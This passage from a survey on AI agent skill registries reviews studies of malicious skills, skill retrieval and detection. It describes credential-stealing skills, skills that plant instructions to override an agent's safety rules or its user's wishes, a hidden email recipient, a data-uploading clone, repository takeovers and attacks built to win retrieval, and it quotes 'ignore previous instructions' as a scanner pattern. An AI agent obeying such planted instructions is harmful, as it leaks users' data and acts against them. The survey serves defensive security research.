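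Their tool, also called Semia, uses a language model to translate each skill into formal facts, including what actions the skill takes, what triggers them, whether a person has to approve them and where data goes. The tool then applies fixed rules to find dangerous combinations of facts, such as a payment that needs no approval.

Wen and colleagues report that more than half of the 13,728 skills have at least one critical risk. The precise figures come from a random sample of 541 skills, which two of the researchers labelled by hand without seeing the tool's results. They judged 301 (55.6%) to be risky, and 278 of those lacked a human approval step.

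That is a weakness, but it matters less in a framework that requires the user's approval for most commands, as Claude Code does by default. Signs of a hostile author were much rarer in the sample. Two skills had obfuscated code, and one contained the address of an attacker's control server.

The researchers also reviewed skills that Semia had flagged and found 17 with critical, exploitable flaws. The maintainers of OpenClaw's registry confirmed all 17. One was a password manager whose author promised that secrets would never enter the agent's context, but the agent could read them in three places, including the command line.

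### Skills confirmed as malicious

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild*, tried to separate deliberate attacks from careless code. In January 2026 they collected 98,380 skills from the same two registries, then used pattern searches and a language model to narrow these to 4,287 candidates. They ran each candidate several times in a container stocked with fake credentials, and 762 did something suspicious, such as sending those credentials to an outside server. Two of the researchers reviewed all 762 separately and confirmed the 157 that both judged malicious, or 0.16% of the collection. The registries removed 147 of these within 30 days of the researchers' report.

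The true number of malicious skills is higher, but it is hard to tell by how much. The researchers did not run skills that matched none of the patterns, and each run lasted at most 60 seconds. To estimate what they had missed, they examined 413 of the unconfirmed candidates and found that 1.9% were attacks that needed more than one session to unfold. At that rate, the unconfirmed candidates would include about 80 more malicious skills, which would raise the share to 0.24%.

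But they also found that 93.2% of the 413 contained "dormant triggers", code that had not activated during the test. If all of these were malicious, the share would be over 4%. That seems unlikely, because most of the unconfirmed skills that did something suspicious turned out to be ordinary tools such as credential managers. Still, the gap between 0.24% and 4% depends on dormant triggers, a category the paper leaves vague.

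Most of the confirmed skills belong to at least one of two types, which the researchers call Data Thieves and Agent Hijackers. Data Thieves download and run outside code, usually to steal credentials. Agent Hijackers use written instructions to override safety rules or the user's wishes. By these definitions, 110 skills are only Data Thieves, 16 are only Agent Hijackers, 8 are both and 23 are neither.

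One actor made 85 of the 157 skills, and 83 of those 85 both collect credentials and run remote scripts. The Data Thieves therefore come mostly from a single campaign, and the proportions are weak evidence of how attackers in general behave.

The Agent Hijackers are fewer but more varied. One is presented as a tool for making the AI truthful but contains five attempts to override the agent's instructions. Another, for Slack, bans the agent from using the tool for asking the user questions. A third has the agent add a hidden recipient to every email with more than one addressee, without asking or telling the user.

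Intent is hard to prove even in the email case. The two registries mostly gather skills from public GitHub repositories, so the author may have written this one for personal use and entered their own address. Anyone else who installed it would still send copies of their mail to a stranger.

The attackers relied on prose far more than on code. Liu, Chen and colleagues labelled 632 problems in the 157 skills, with 84.2% in SKILL.md and 8.5% in scripts.

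Other teams have also confirmed malicious skills by hand. In *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, a report from the security company Snyk, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026) confirmed 76 in a historical copy of ClawHub. They did not have time to review everything their scanner flagged, and they counted each republication of a skill separately. *MalSkills* (2026) describes a detector that flagged 620 skills across seven registries. Manual review confirmed 400 as malicious, including 262 previously unreported ones on three registries that already ran security checks.

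### Why the percentages differ

Some registries publish their own security verdicts. In *ClawHub Security Signals*, Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026) released ClawHub's automated verdicts on 67,453 skills as of 31 May 2026. The team came from NVIDIA and the OpenClaw Foundation, which runs ClawHub. A language model rated 37.8% of the skills suspicious and 0.3% malicious.

"Suspicious" here means that someone should review the skill before trusting it. A skill for controlling Roku streaming devices, written by a known OpenClaw maintainer, got this rating because it could take commands through Telegram but didn't properly disclose this. A malicious rating can reflect harm to others rather than to the user. One skill received it for openly offering to get around CAPTCHAs and bot detection, which mainly harms websites.

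Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*, collected 238,180 unique skills from three registries and GitHub and compared the results of different scanners. The share of skills flagged ranged from 3.8% for one scanner on skills.sh to 41.9% for another on ClawHub. Some of this difference comes from the registries, but the choice of scanner seems to matter more. The researchers ran two scanners on both registries, and the share flagged differed between the registries by only 3 percentage points for one scanner and 12 for the other.

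They also checked whether a flagged skill made sense as part of the software project it came from. They had a language model compare the skill with the project's documentation and code for 2,887 skill-repository pairs in which two scanners had flagged the skill. Only 15 pairs (0.52%) still looked suspicious. Two people who reviewed 18 of the repositories judged all of them to be benign.

The paper's abstract gives the 0.52% without its denominator, so a reader could mistake it for the share of all skills. An attacker could also evade the check fairly easily by writing a repository to match the skill, and the model read at most three code files from each repository. The check excluded ClawHub skills, which have no GitHub repository to compare.

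| Study and date of data | What the researchers counted | Count | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Wang and colleagues, December 2025 | Any risky pattern, by software | 8,126 | 31,132 skills left after filtering | 26.1% |
| | High-severity pattern, by software | 1,619 | 31,132 skills left after filtering | 5.2% |
| | Clear signs of malicious intent, by manual review | 23 | 87 highest-risk skills | 26.4% |
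| Liu, Chen and colleagues, January 2026 | Suspicious pattern, by software | 4,287 | 98,380 skills | 4.4% |
| | Malicious, by test run and manual review | 157 | 98,380 skills | 0.16% |
| Wen and colleagues, published May 2026 | Critical risk, by software | More than half | 13,728 skills | Over 50% |
| | Any risk, by manual labelling | 301 | 541 sampled skills | 55.6% |
| Holzbauer and colleagues, March 2026 | Flagged by at least one of five scanners | 8,402 | 27,111 skills on skills.sh | 31.0% |
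| | Flagged by all five | 33 | 27,111 skills on skills.sh | 0.12% |
| | Still suspicious alongside its repository | 15 | 2,887 pairs already flagged | 0.52% |
| Koc and colleagues, May 2026 | Rated suspicious, by software | 25,504 | 67,453 skills on ClawHub | 37.8% |
| | Rated malicious, by software | 206 | 67,453 skills on ClawHub | 0.3% |

The results differ mainly because they count different categories of problem. If a benign skill reads an API key, contacts a web service and runs a command without asking for approval, the first study could count it as a risky pattern, Semia could report a missing approval step, and ClawHub could rate it suspicious. It would still not belong among the 157 malicious skills, and all four results could be correct.

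Publicity can blur these categories. Holzbauer and colleagues cite an earlier Snyk audit of 3,984 skills whose title includes the phrase "1467 Malicious Payloads". They describe those 1,467 skills, 36.8% of the total, as having more minor flaws, such as hard-coded keys, and put the share with critical flaws at 13.4%. The 76 skills that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues confirmed as malicious by hand are a much safer basis for claims about malice.

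A scanner's settings affect how many skills it flags, even when it looks for similar categories of problem. The two studies led by Liu covered the same registries a month apart, and each began by searching for 14 patterns. The first search flagged 41% of the skills and the second flagged 4.4%. Part of the drop is because the second list of patterns no longer included libraries without a fixed version, but the later search was probably stricter as well.

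Scanner errors add to this because malicious skills are rare. Suppose 160 of 100,000 skills are malicious, and a scanner catches every one but wrongly flags 5% of the others. It would flag about 5,150 skills, or about 5% of the total, and 97% of those flags would be false.

Flagged rates depend partly on which skills are sampled. Holzbauer and colleagues found scripts in 44% of ClawHub skills but only 12% to 16% of those from the other sources. In the study by Liu, Wang and colleagues, 40.6% of skills with scripts were flagged, against 24.2% of the rest, so scans of ClawHub should produce more warnings. The 7,353 skills deleted before the first study's analysis may well have included a higher share of malicious ones than usual, since registries and authors remove skills after complaints, and omitting them would lower the rate.

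Duplicates can distort both the numerator and the denominator of a percentage. Roughly a fifth of the approximately 296,000 skills that Holzbauer and colleagues downloaded were copies. Among the 157 malicious skills, 85 came from one actor, who used a single template. Counting those 85 as one would halve the rate to about 0.07%, which is a better measure of the number of attackers but a worse measure of how many malicious skills a user could install. Counting repositories instead of skills raises the rate. On skills.sh, the registry's scanners flagged 19.3% of skills, but 45.9% of repositories contained at least one flagged skill.

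### Campaigns and install counts

An average over a whole registry also doesn't show how quickly attackers can add malicious skills. *SkillGate* (2026) reports that in February 2026 a campaign known as ClawHavoc spread credential-stealing programs through fake productivity skills on ClawHub. According to Koc and colleagues, the security company Koi audited 2,857 skills there and found 341 malicious ones, or about one in eight. Koi later raised its count to 824 as the registry grew. Some skills tricked users into running a fake installer, while others contained disguised shell commands or gave the attacker remote control of the machine.

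*SkillGate* cites a higher figure of 1,184 malicious packages, or roughly 20% of the skills listed. If both numbers are right, ClawHub had about 5,900 skills at the time. It had 18,412 by 9 March, according to Holzbauer and colleagues, and *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) reports a count of 65,175 in June. Even if none of the 1,184 packages had been removed, this growth alone would have reduced their share to 6% in March and under 2% in June.

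Koi's audit is still good evidence that ClawHub was unusually dangerous for a time. But Koi is a security vendor and benefits from attention to the threat, and its count covers the registry when it was new and much smaller. At the end of May, ClawHub's own software rated 0.3% of skills malicious. That figure isn't directly comparable with Koi's, because the skills were assessed by a different party and those already taken down would not appear in the data.

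Attackers also copy skills that users already trust. The cloned skills in a July 2026 campaign had over 1.7 million reported installs, and reports of look-alike skills followed in November.

The 1.7 million figure counts installs, so it cannot be read as the number of victims. One person can install a skill on several machines, and automated systems can install it each time they set up a new environment. Attackers can also inflate the count to make a skill look popular. After installation, an agent may never load the skill, may refuse the harmful step, or may run it in a sandbox with nothing to steal. To count victims, investigators would need evidence from the affected machines or from the server that received the stolen data.

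Install counts can also be too low. Xiong and Zhang excluded ClawHub's install counts from their analysis because some installs go unreported. They used downloads instead, as a measure of attention rather than active use. The top 10% of skills received 47% of all downloads, so the harm a malicious skill can do depends heavily on whether it reaches that group.

### Impersonation and later changes

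The 85 skills from one actor each impersonated a different brand by name, across 15 industries including finance and healthcare. The actor tailored the visible parts to each brand and reused the rest, including 26 identical lines. The shared text included a claim that credentials were "never transmitted", but the installation command downloaded and ran a program from the attacker's server. A user looking to connect an agent to a particular service would find a skill with the right name and a reassuring statement about privacy.

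An attacker can also copy a legitimate skill almost exactly. Liu, Chen and colleagues found a clone of a PowerPoint skill that was 98.3% identical to the original. Three added lines directed the agent to run a backup script that uploaded the user's file to an outside server.

This may not have been a real attack. It closely resembles the demonstration that Schmotz and colleagues published in October 2025, and its name, Full Upload Injected PPTX, sounds like a test label. A registry that gathers public repositories automatically could have picked up a researcher's test file. Anyone who installed it would still have been exposed, and could easily have missed three lines out of 487.

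Users have few signals for telling a copy from the original. Xiong and Zhang found that in June, 78% of skills on ClawHub had neither a star nor a comment. Popularity offers only limited reassurance. Liu, Wang and colleagues describe a cloud backup skill with 2,847 downloads whose script collected API keys, SSH settings and Git credentials and sent them to an outside address.

A skill can also become malicious after people have started to rely on it, through a harmful update or a stolen account. Holzbauer and colleagues identified a way to take over a skill without stealing a password. For many skills, Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory link to GitHub instead of keeping their own copies. When a developer renames a GitHub account, the old address redirects to the new one, and the old name may become available. An attacker who registers the old name and creates a repository with the same name as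 the original then controls what users download through the registry's link.

The researchers found 121 skills that depended on seven such repositories. Half of the affected skills on skills.sh had 25 downloads or fewer, but one had 2,032. The researchers registered the old account names to keep attackers out and reported the problem to the registries. They showed that a takeover was possible but describe no case of an attacker carrying one out.

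Such a takeover would mainly affect new users and people who update, since files already on disk don't change until something replaces them. ClawHub is less exposed to this attack because it distributes the files itself, but an author can still upload a harmful new version. The prevalence studies don't estimate how often this happens, because each assessed a skill's contents at a single point in time.

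## Controlling which skills are retrieved into the context

A dangerous skill in a registry can't influence an agent that never reads it. When a library holds tens of thousands of skills, software has to pick a few for each request, and this step can screen out unsuitable skills before the agent reads them. Most research on skill retrieval aims to help agents finish more tasks, but some recent work also measures which unwanted skills are retrieved alongside the right one.

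### Searching a large library

*SkillRouter* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches about 80,000 skills in two steps. First, an embedding model finds the 20 skills whose vectors are closest to the request's. This is fast because the software computes the skills' vectors in advance, but a skill has the same vector whatever the user asks for. A second model, called a reranker, then reads the request together with each of the 20 skills and ranks them. It can use details that the vectors miss, but it would be too slow to run on the whole library.

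Experts had identified the right skills for 75 test requests, and the system ranked one of those skills first for 74.0% of the requests. After the first step, nearly all the candidates are on topic, and a reranker trained to compare them with each other scored 30.7 points higher than one trained to judge each candidate alone.

Agents usually choose a skill from its name and description, but search software can also read its instructions. When Zheng and colleagues hid the instructions from the software, the share of requests for which it ranked a right skill first fell by 37 to 44 percentage points, depending on the models. They then had a language model write a fuller description of each right skill from its complete text. In three two-step systems, this recovered more than half the loss, but reading the instructions directly was still better by 7 to 21 points. An embedding model that the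 researchers had trained only on names and ordinary descriptions did worse with the fuller descriptions, falling from 51.3% to 32.0%.

However, indexing more text doesn't always help agents complete tasks. In *SkillSeek* (2026), adding the raw instructions to the search index lowered agents' task completion rate by 3.2%. The two studies measured different things, and a retriever can rank the right skill first more often without helping the agent complete more tasks.

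### What agents lose when they have to search

Researchers often test skills by giving the agent exactly the ones it needs. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, removed this help in stages. They used 84 tasks from SkillsBench, a benchmark with skills written for each task, and a library of 34,198 real skills from public repositories. The table shows task completion rates for two of the three models they tested.

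| What the agent had | Claude Opus 4.6 (%) | Qwen3.5-397B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The task's own skills, and an instruction to load them all | 55.4 | 41.2 |
| The same skills, but the agent decided which to load | 51.2 | 31.6 |
| The same skills, mixed with distracting ones | 43.5 | 33.7 |
| A library to search that included the task's own skills | 40.1 | 26.7 |
| A library to search without them | 38.4 | 19.7 |
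| No skills | 35.4 | 20.5 |

For Opus, the benefit of skills shrank from 20 points to 3. Qwen and the third model, Kimi K2.5, scored slightly lower than they did without skills (19.8% against 21.8% for Kimi). These two differences are small enough to be chance, but they give no reason to think that searching the library helped either model once the skills tailored to the tasks were gone.

Part of the loss came from agents not loading skills they already had. When Opus could choose which skills to load, it loaded all of a task's own skills in 49% of runs, and in 31% when distracting skills were also available. Search caused further losses. A single search based on the task description put 47.0% of the right skills in the top five. Letting the agent repeat the search with revised queries raised this to 65.5% at best.

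The 20-point benefit is probably larger than most users would see, because SkillsBench's skills fit their tasks unusually closely. For example, the skills for a flood-data task include the exact web address to use and code for counting the flood days. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a general benchmark with no skills of its own, searching the library raised Opus's score from 57.7% to 61.4%, which is a modest gain given the risk of letting an agent read instructions from thousands of strangers.

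### On topic but wrong

The SkillRouter benchmark includes three skills that a search for help with transcription could easily return.

| Skill | What it does | Right for the request? |
|---|---|---|
| speech-to-text | Transcribes audio or video on the user's own machine, with timestamps | Yes |
| audio-transcriber | Sends audio files to a general cloud transcription service | No |
| video-subtitle-sync | Adjusts the timing of existing subtitles | No |

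The subtitle skill would fail to produce a transcript. The cloud skill is more of a security concern, because it could produce a good transcript while sending a private recording to another company. Both skills are on topic, so ranking by topical similarity is unlikely to put either far down the list.

*Skill Is Not Document* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) points out that returning two relevant passages in a document search is usually harmless, whereas an agent acts on the skills it retrieves. Two relevant skills may duplicate or contradict each other, or not work together. In the paper's test, a language model judged whether sets of closely related skills could serve a single natural request, and it accepted only 56.3% of the pairs and 36.5% of the sets of three.

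Training on the rejected sets improved the reranker but not the embedding model. This makes sense because the same two skills may work well together for one request and be redundant for another, and a fixed vector can't reflect that.

### Three measures of a retrieved list

Ding and colleagues measure how often the software retrieves a conflicting sibling, a skill that has the right general purpose but fails the current request. For each test request, they mark one helpful skill and one conflicting sibling, then examine the list of K top-ranked skills that the software returns.

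| Metric | Share of requests for which the top K skills include |
|---|---|
| Recall@K | the helpful skill |
| Harmful sibling rate, HSR@K | the conflicting sibling |
| CleanHit@K | the helpful skill but not the conflicting sibling |

Suppose the software returns three skills in response to the earlier request for both a map and a table of distances. The first produces both outputs, the second computes the distances but returns only the map, and the third is unrelated. For this request, Recall@3 = 1 because the list includes the helpful skill, and HSR@3 = 1 because it also includes the map-only skill. CleanHit@3 is therefore 0, even though the software ranked the helpful skill first.

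| The top three include | Recall@3 | HSR@3 | CleanHit@3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The helpful skill only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both skills | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The conflicting sibling only | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The published scores are averages over many requests. A retriever that matches only on topic will tend to return both skills, so it can score well on Recall@K and badly on HSR@K.

The term "harmful" overstates what HSR@K measures, because a conflicting sibling need not be malicious. The metric also counts only the one marked sibling, so a list with an HSR of zero could still contain other unsuitable skills. It measures which skills the agent is offered, and these may differ from the skills it loads.

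### Keeping one skill from each group

In the first version of the same paper (June 2026), Ding proposed SkillResolve, a method for keeping siblings off the list. It groups skills that offer the same capability, scores each one for the current request, keeps only the best in each group, and ranks the remaining skills together. In the example, the two mapping skills would form a group, and the method should keep the one that returns both outputs when the request is for distances.

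On the benchmark as it stood in June, SkillResolve reached a Recall@3 of 0.766 and an HSR@3 of 0, meaning that none of its top-three lists contained the marked sibling. Without the step that keeps only one skill per group, HSR@3 was 0.236.

The method can fail in two ways. It may put the siblings in different groups, which lets both compete for a place on the list, or it may group them correctly and then keep the wrong one. An upper bound on HSR@K adds the two risks together:

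HSR@K ≤ ε₀(1 − p_B) + μ_K

- p_B is the probability that the grouping separates the helpful skill from its sibling, so 1 − p_B is the probability that they share a group.
- ε₀ is the probability that the method keeps the conflicting sibling when they do share a group.
- μ_K is the probability that the grouping separates them and the conflicting sibling also reaches the top K.

Suppose the grouping separates the two skills for 10% of requests, and the sibling reaches the top three in 7% of all requests despite being in a separate group. In the other 90%, suppose the method keeps the wrong skill 20% of the time. The bound is then 0.20 × 0.90 + 0.07 = 0.25, so the sibling appears in at most a quarter of the lists. The true figure may be lower, because a wrongly kept sibling can still rank too low to make the list.

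Keeping the wrong skill is also a worse mistake in SkillResolve than in an ordinary search, because SkillResolve would have removed the mapping skill the agent needed. An ordinary search might have returned both mapping skills, and the agent could have read them and chosen correctly.

### The October revision

In October 2026, Ding and colleagues released a revised paper built around the SameCapRisk-Bench benchmark. It doesn't test SkillResolve. The main evaluation has 1,235 queries of three types, and the results depend heavily on query type.

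- In the 411 source-task queries, the requirement comes from an existing task, such as a medical calculation or a theorem problem. The researchers changed the relevant part of a similar skill so that it violates the requirement.
- The 774 source-role queries ask for a particular kind of evidence. A request for criteria to guide a code review needs a skill that interprets the policy, while a request about a past review needs one that summarises the case record.
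- The 50 output-interface queries specify exactly what the skill must return or change, as in the map example.

The researchers tested four published skill retrievers, including those from the SkillRouter and R3-Skill projects described above.

| Retriever | All queries: Recall@3 | All queries: HSR@3 | All queries: CleanHit@3 | Source-task: Recall@3 | Source-task: HSR@3 | Source-task: CleanHit@3 |
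|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillRet | 0.903 | 0.344 | 0.564 | 0.766 | 0.737 | 0.046 |
| SkillSight | 0.926 | 0.388 | 0.547 | 0.876 | 0.827 | 0.075 |
| SkillRouter | 0.939 | 0.386 | 0.564 | 0.847 | 0.852 | 0.029 |
| R3-Skill | 0.944 | 0.393 | 0.563 | 0.893 | 0.881 | 0.044 |

The retrievers had high Recall@3 over all queries, from 0.903 to 0.944, but on source-task queries 74% to 88% of the lists included the conflicting sibling and at most 7.5% were clean. The overall scores look better because nearly two thirds of the queries are source-role queries, for which HSR@3 was only about 0.10 to 0.12. Source-task queries seem closer to what a user would ask an agent, so their scores are probably the better guide to ordinary use.

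The sibling also ranked first for 24.8% to 29.2% of the source-task queries, so an agent that always loaded the top result would load the wrong skill for at least about a quarter of those queries.

Even when given the query and the full text of both skills, Qwen3-4B, a small model, chose the correct skill in only 298 of 466 source-task cases (64%). It chose the wrong skill in 77 cases and abstained or gave an unusable answer in the rest. A stronger model would probably do better, but the result shows why it is risky to offer both skills and rely on the agent to choose correctly.

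### Longer inputs and better groups

One cause of these errors is that rerankers often process only the beginning of a skill. With a limit of 512 tokens, one reranker received identical text for the helpful skill and its sibling in 302 of the 411 source-task queries, because the passage that distinguishes them came after the cutoff. Raising the limit to 4,096 tokens reduced the number of such queries to 57.

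The longer input improved the reranker's top choice, reducing the share of source-task queries with the sibling ranked first from 31.9% to 23.6%. But CleanHit@3 rose only from 0.056 to 0.063, which could be chance. To keep the sibling out of the top three, the reranker has to place it below three other skills, which may do something else entirely. A model that ranks by relevance is unlikely to do that, even if it reads more of the text.

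Changing the length of the list involves a trade-off. With a general-purpose embedding model, lengthening it from 3 skills to 20 raised Recall over all queries from 0.811 to 0.937, but also raised HSR from 0.329 to 0.833.

Grouping has more effect on the whole list. Ding and colleagues took SkillSight's scores and used different groupings to decide which skills to keep.

| SkillSight's list | Recall@3 | HSR@3 | CleanHit@3 |
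|---|---|---|---|
| No grouping | 0.926 | 0.388 | 0.547 |
| Groups based on similar text | 0.834 | 0.155 | 0.778 |
| Groups taken from the benchmark's own records | 0.842 | 0.105 | 0.842 |

Text-based groups cut the sibling's exposure by more than half but lower Recall by about 9 points. Developers could not achieve the gain in the last row in practice, because it depends on the benchmark's hidden record of which skills form a pair. With a new library, they would have to work out which skills are paired from the skills themselves.

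The last row helps locate the remaining errors. Siblings always share a group in that row, so p_B and μ_K in the bound are both zero, and all of the 0.105 comes from keeping the wrong skill. With text-based groups, the gap between Recall and CleanHit shows that 5.6% of the lists still contained both siblings because the grouping had separated them.

This weakens the June result considerably. Text-based groups gave an HSR@3 of zero in June but 0.155 in October, so the method doesn't guarantee the zero found on the June test cases. Even ideal groups left the sibling on about a tenth of the lists. SkillResolve's own scoring might choose better than SkillSight's, but nobody has shown this on the revised benchmark. Both versions support the more modest conclusion that keeping one skill per group greatly reduces exposure.

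Real libraries could be even harder. Many of the benchmark's pairs share most of their text by design, which makes them easy to group, but skills written independently for the same job may use quite different words. The labels also need some caution because the researchers haven't measured agreement between independent human reviewers. Two language models checked a sample of 96 pairs and fully agreed with the recorded labels for 88, and the follow-up led to five corrections across the benchmark.

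### Choosing not to load a skill

Every method so far gives the agent a skill, even though the agent would often do just as well without one. In *Towards Strategy-Level RSI for Skill-Augmented Agents*, Guo, Sui and colleagues (2026) propose SkillApt, which takes one candidate skill and decides whether to load it.

SkillApt learns from pairs of runs in which the same model attempts the same task with and without the skill. Each pair gets a value y. It is 1 if only the run with the skill was correct, 0 if only the run without it was correct, and ½ if the skill made no difference to correctness. For a new task, the system finds up to five similar past tasks for that skill, gives each a weight w according to its similarity, and calculates

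p = (0.5 + Σwy) / (1 + Σw)

The system loads the skill only if p is above 0.5. Suppose there are two similar past tasks, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. The skill turned a wrong answer into a right one in the first task and made no difference in the second. Then p = (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.65, and the system loads the skill. If the skill had made no difference in either task, p would be 0.5 and the system would abstain. It also abstains when it has no evidence.

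The researchers tested 20 skills for logic problems and medical calculations on 160 new tasks.

| Policy | Tasks solved (%) | Skill loaded (%) | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never load | 81.9 | 0 | 856 |
| Let a language model decide | 91.3 | 98.8 | 1,812 |
| SkillApt | 91.3 | 26.3 | 1,189 |

The language model loaded nearly every skill because nearly every skill looked relevant. SkillApt solved as many tasks while loading about a quarter as many skills. It learned from 240 pairs of runs, each with one run that used the skill and one that didn't. Both runs were correct in 204 of the pairs, so a record of only the successes with the skill would credit the skill for problems the model could already solve. When the researchers used only such a record, the system loaded the skill 99.4% of the time.

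Loading an unsuitable skill usually only wasted tokens. In a separate test of 199 tasks, loading a closely related but wrong skill turned 12 correct answers into incorrect ones, and 6 of those errors recurred in a rerun.

Abstaining by default is appealing for security because an unknown skill stays out of the context until there is evidence that it helps. But getting that evidence requires running the skill, and a malicious skill could do harm during the trial unless it runs in a sandbox. SkillApt also scores only the answers and their cost, so a skill that solved the task while secretly copying the user's files would still score well. The experiments covered only text skills without scripts, and the gain in a smaller replication with Claude Sonnet 4.6 could be due to chance.

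### Letting the agent decide whether to search

In *SKILLBROWSER*, Ye, Jiang and Guo (2026) move the decision to before the search. Their goal, which they call selective exposure, is to give the agent only the instructions it needs for the task at hand. The agent starts with one fixed skill that explains how to search the library. If it gets stuck or needs a method it doesn't know, it describes the capability it wants, and the software returns five skills. If it never searches, no skill from the library enters its context.

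Most frameworks list every skill for the agent, which works badly when the library is large. In one test, Qwen3.6-Plus loaded the right skill 71.2% of the time when given 4 skill descriptions and 7.1% of the time when given 512.

With a library of 26,262 skills, SkillBrowser did better than a single automatic search using the same search software in 23 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark. With all the results pooled, SkillBrowser solved 78.59% of tasks and the single search solved 74.64%. The two systems differ in when they search and what they search for, so the gain doesn't come only from searching less.

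The researchers also separated tasks that a model failed without a skill but solved with the right one from tasks it solved either way. In the table, "selective" means SkillBrowser, and "automatic" means the search that always adds skills.

| Model | Skill needed: agent searched (%) | Skill needed: solved, selective / automatic (%) | Skill not needed: agent searched (%) | Skill not needed: solved, selective / automatic (%) |
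|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 74.9 | 67.1 / 67.1 | 66.5 | 95.2 / 85.4 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 80.3 | 76.2 / 77.4 | 77.4 | 99.1 / 95.8 |
| GLM-5.1 | 84.0 | 85.3 / 77.1 | 88.2 | 98.2 / 95.1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 30.3 | 46.2 / 72.4 | 45.1 | 98.8 / 93.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 34.0 | 26.2 / 74.5 | 43.4 | 97.4 / 93.7 |

Letting the agent decide whether to search for a skill protected it from distraction when it didn't need one. But the agents were poor judges of when they did. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite searched in only about a third of the tasks that called for a skill, and solved far fewer of those tasks as a result. In these totals, three of the five models searched more often when they didn't need a skill than when they did, though the mix of benchmarks may explain some of that.

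Other studies also found that models use skills they don't need. *Skill-Use* (2026) gave six models 53 tasks that were related to a skill's topic but didn't need its procedure. The models that followed skills best tended to be the most likely to use them unnecessarily, mostly when asked for documents in the skill's subject area. In *Skill or Skip?* (2026), training a small model to decide whether to use a skill improved its results, but telling it to avoid unnecessary skills or giving it an explicit option to skip them did not.

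### When the malicious skill is the best match

All of these methods select for usefulness, and a malicious skill can be useful. For example, a PDF skill could fill in forms perfectly and also send each document to an outside server. It would meet every requirement in the user's request, so a retrieval test would probably count it as the helpful skill, and retrieving it would raise both Recall and CleanHit. *CompSkill* (2026), which bases its selections on quotations from skills and outcomes from past runs, explicitly warns that such evidence doesn't certify a skill as safe. Ye and colleagues likewise state that selective exposure doesn't verify whether a skill is trustworthy.

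Keeping one skill per group could even increase the risk. If the malicious PDF skill scored slightly higher than the benign ones, the method would remove all the benign ones from the list, and the agent would have no alternative.

Attackers also have a reason to compete for retrieval. *Surviving the Router* (Najjar, Scionis and colleagues, 2026) found that existing attacks succeeded 87% to 97% less often when their skills had to compete with others. Malicious skills written with retrieval in mind recovered part of that loss, succeeding in 22.0% of cases compared with 10.0% for an earlier attack. *MetaCascade* (Wen, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents retrieved and selected a malicious skill in 74.24% of cases on average, and in 63.33% across four defences, including SkillResolve.

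The lower of these two success rates counts an attack only if the harmful program runs, while the higher one requires only that the agent choose the skill. Together they suggest that a large library gives some accidental protection against crude attacks but much less against an attacker who has prepared for its size. Tests that install a malicious skill in advance therefore overstate the attack rate for a skill that is one of thousands in a searchable library.

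Filtering skills before ranking them by relevance offers firmer protection. In *Learning by Doing* (2026), a system that builds skills from verified records of past work, the search first removes any skill that the caller isn't allowed to read, that has been retired, that has an unresolved conflict, or whose stated conditions don't match the request. It ranks only the remaining skills, so a close match can't bring back an excluded one. A company could use the same design to admit only skills that its security team has approved, though the protection would then depend on the quality of the team's review. *SkillSeek* suggests combining retrieval with an automatic risk score for each skill before the agent loads it, which would work only as well as the software can tell malicious packages from legitimate ones.

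## Detecting malicious skills before they are used

Two figures measure how well a detector of malicious skills works: recall, the share of malicious skills it flags, and the false positive rate, the share of harmless skills it flags. Neither figure means much without the other, since a detector that flagged every skill would have perfect recall but no practical use.

### Fixed rules

The simplest scanners search a package's files for known patterns, such as a path to stored SSH keys or the phrase "ignore previous instructions". Some also analyse the scripts and count the calls that start programs or contact the network. Antivirus services such as VirusTotal compare files with known malware. These checks are fast, use little compute, and produce the same result each time.

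Rules that match text can flag harmless skills because they ignore the text's purpose. Hou and Yang (2026), in *SkillSieve*, ran their rules on 52 packages for the workplace platform Feishu and flagged 14. One was a mail skill whose documentation quoted "Ignore previous instructions" as an example of what to block. Ordinary timestamps and long web addresses triggered other rules. A language model then cleared 13 of the 14. The remaining skill stored an app's secret key in a plain text file.

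Making a scanner's rules stricter or looser doesn't let it reliably separate malicious skills from harmless ones. On a test set of 390 skills, the rule-based scanner ClawVet caught 53% of the malicious skills and flagged 45% of the harmless ones. Another scanner, SkillScan, caught every malicious skill but flagged 92% of the harmless ones.

### A language model as judge

A language model can compare a skill's purpose with its behavior. A request for an API key is reasonable in a skill that connects to a web service and odd in one that formats text, but a rule about API keys treats both the same.

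A detector needs the whole skill package, not only SKILL.md. *Structured Security Auditing and Robustness Enhancement for Untrusted Agent Skills* (Lv, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well Qwen2.5-14B could label 147 packages as benign, suspicious or malicious. The model labelled 64% correctly when given only SKILL.md and 79% when given all the files. An automated evidence-gathering tool identified none of the malicious packages from SKILL.md alone and 67% from the full package.

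### Staged triage in SkillSieve

Reviewing every skill with several models is expensive, so SkillSieve starts with cheap checks and uses language models only on the skills that look risky.

The first stage applies about 60 pattern rules, analyses the scripts and checks the metadata for warning signs, such as a name close to that of a popular skill. It also counts features such as outside links and urgent wording. A formula combines these results into a risk score between 0 and 1, and a skill that scores below 0.3 passes as safe.

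In the second stage, the model Kimi 2.5 works through four questions about each remaining skill and gives a risk score from 0 to 1 for each.

| Question | Weight |
|---|---|
| Do the instructions match the stated purpose? | 0.35 |
| Does the purpose justify the permissions? | 0.25 |
| Does the skill conceal actions or bypass safety rules? | 0.25 |
| Do the scripts and commands match SKILL.md? | 0.15 |

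A skill moves on to the next stage if its weighted sum is at least 0.4. Every question has a weight below 0.4, so one bad answer is never enough to move a skill on. For example, a skill with the worst possible score on the first question and zero on the rest would total 0.35 and pass as safe.

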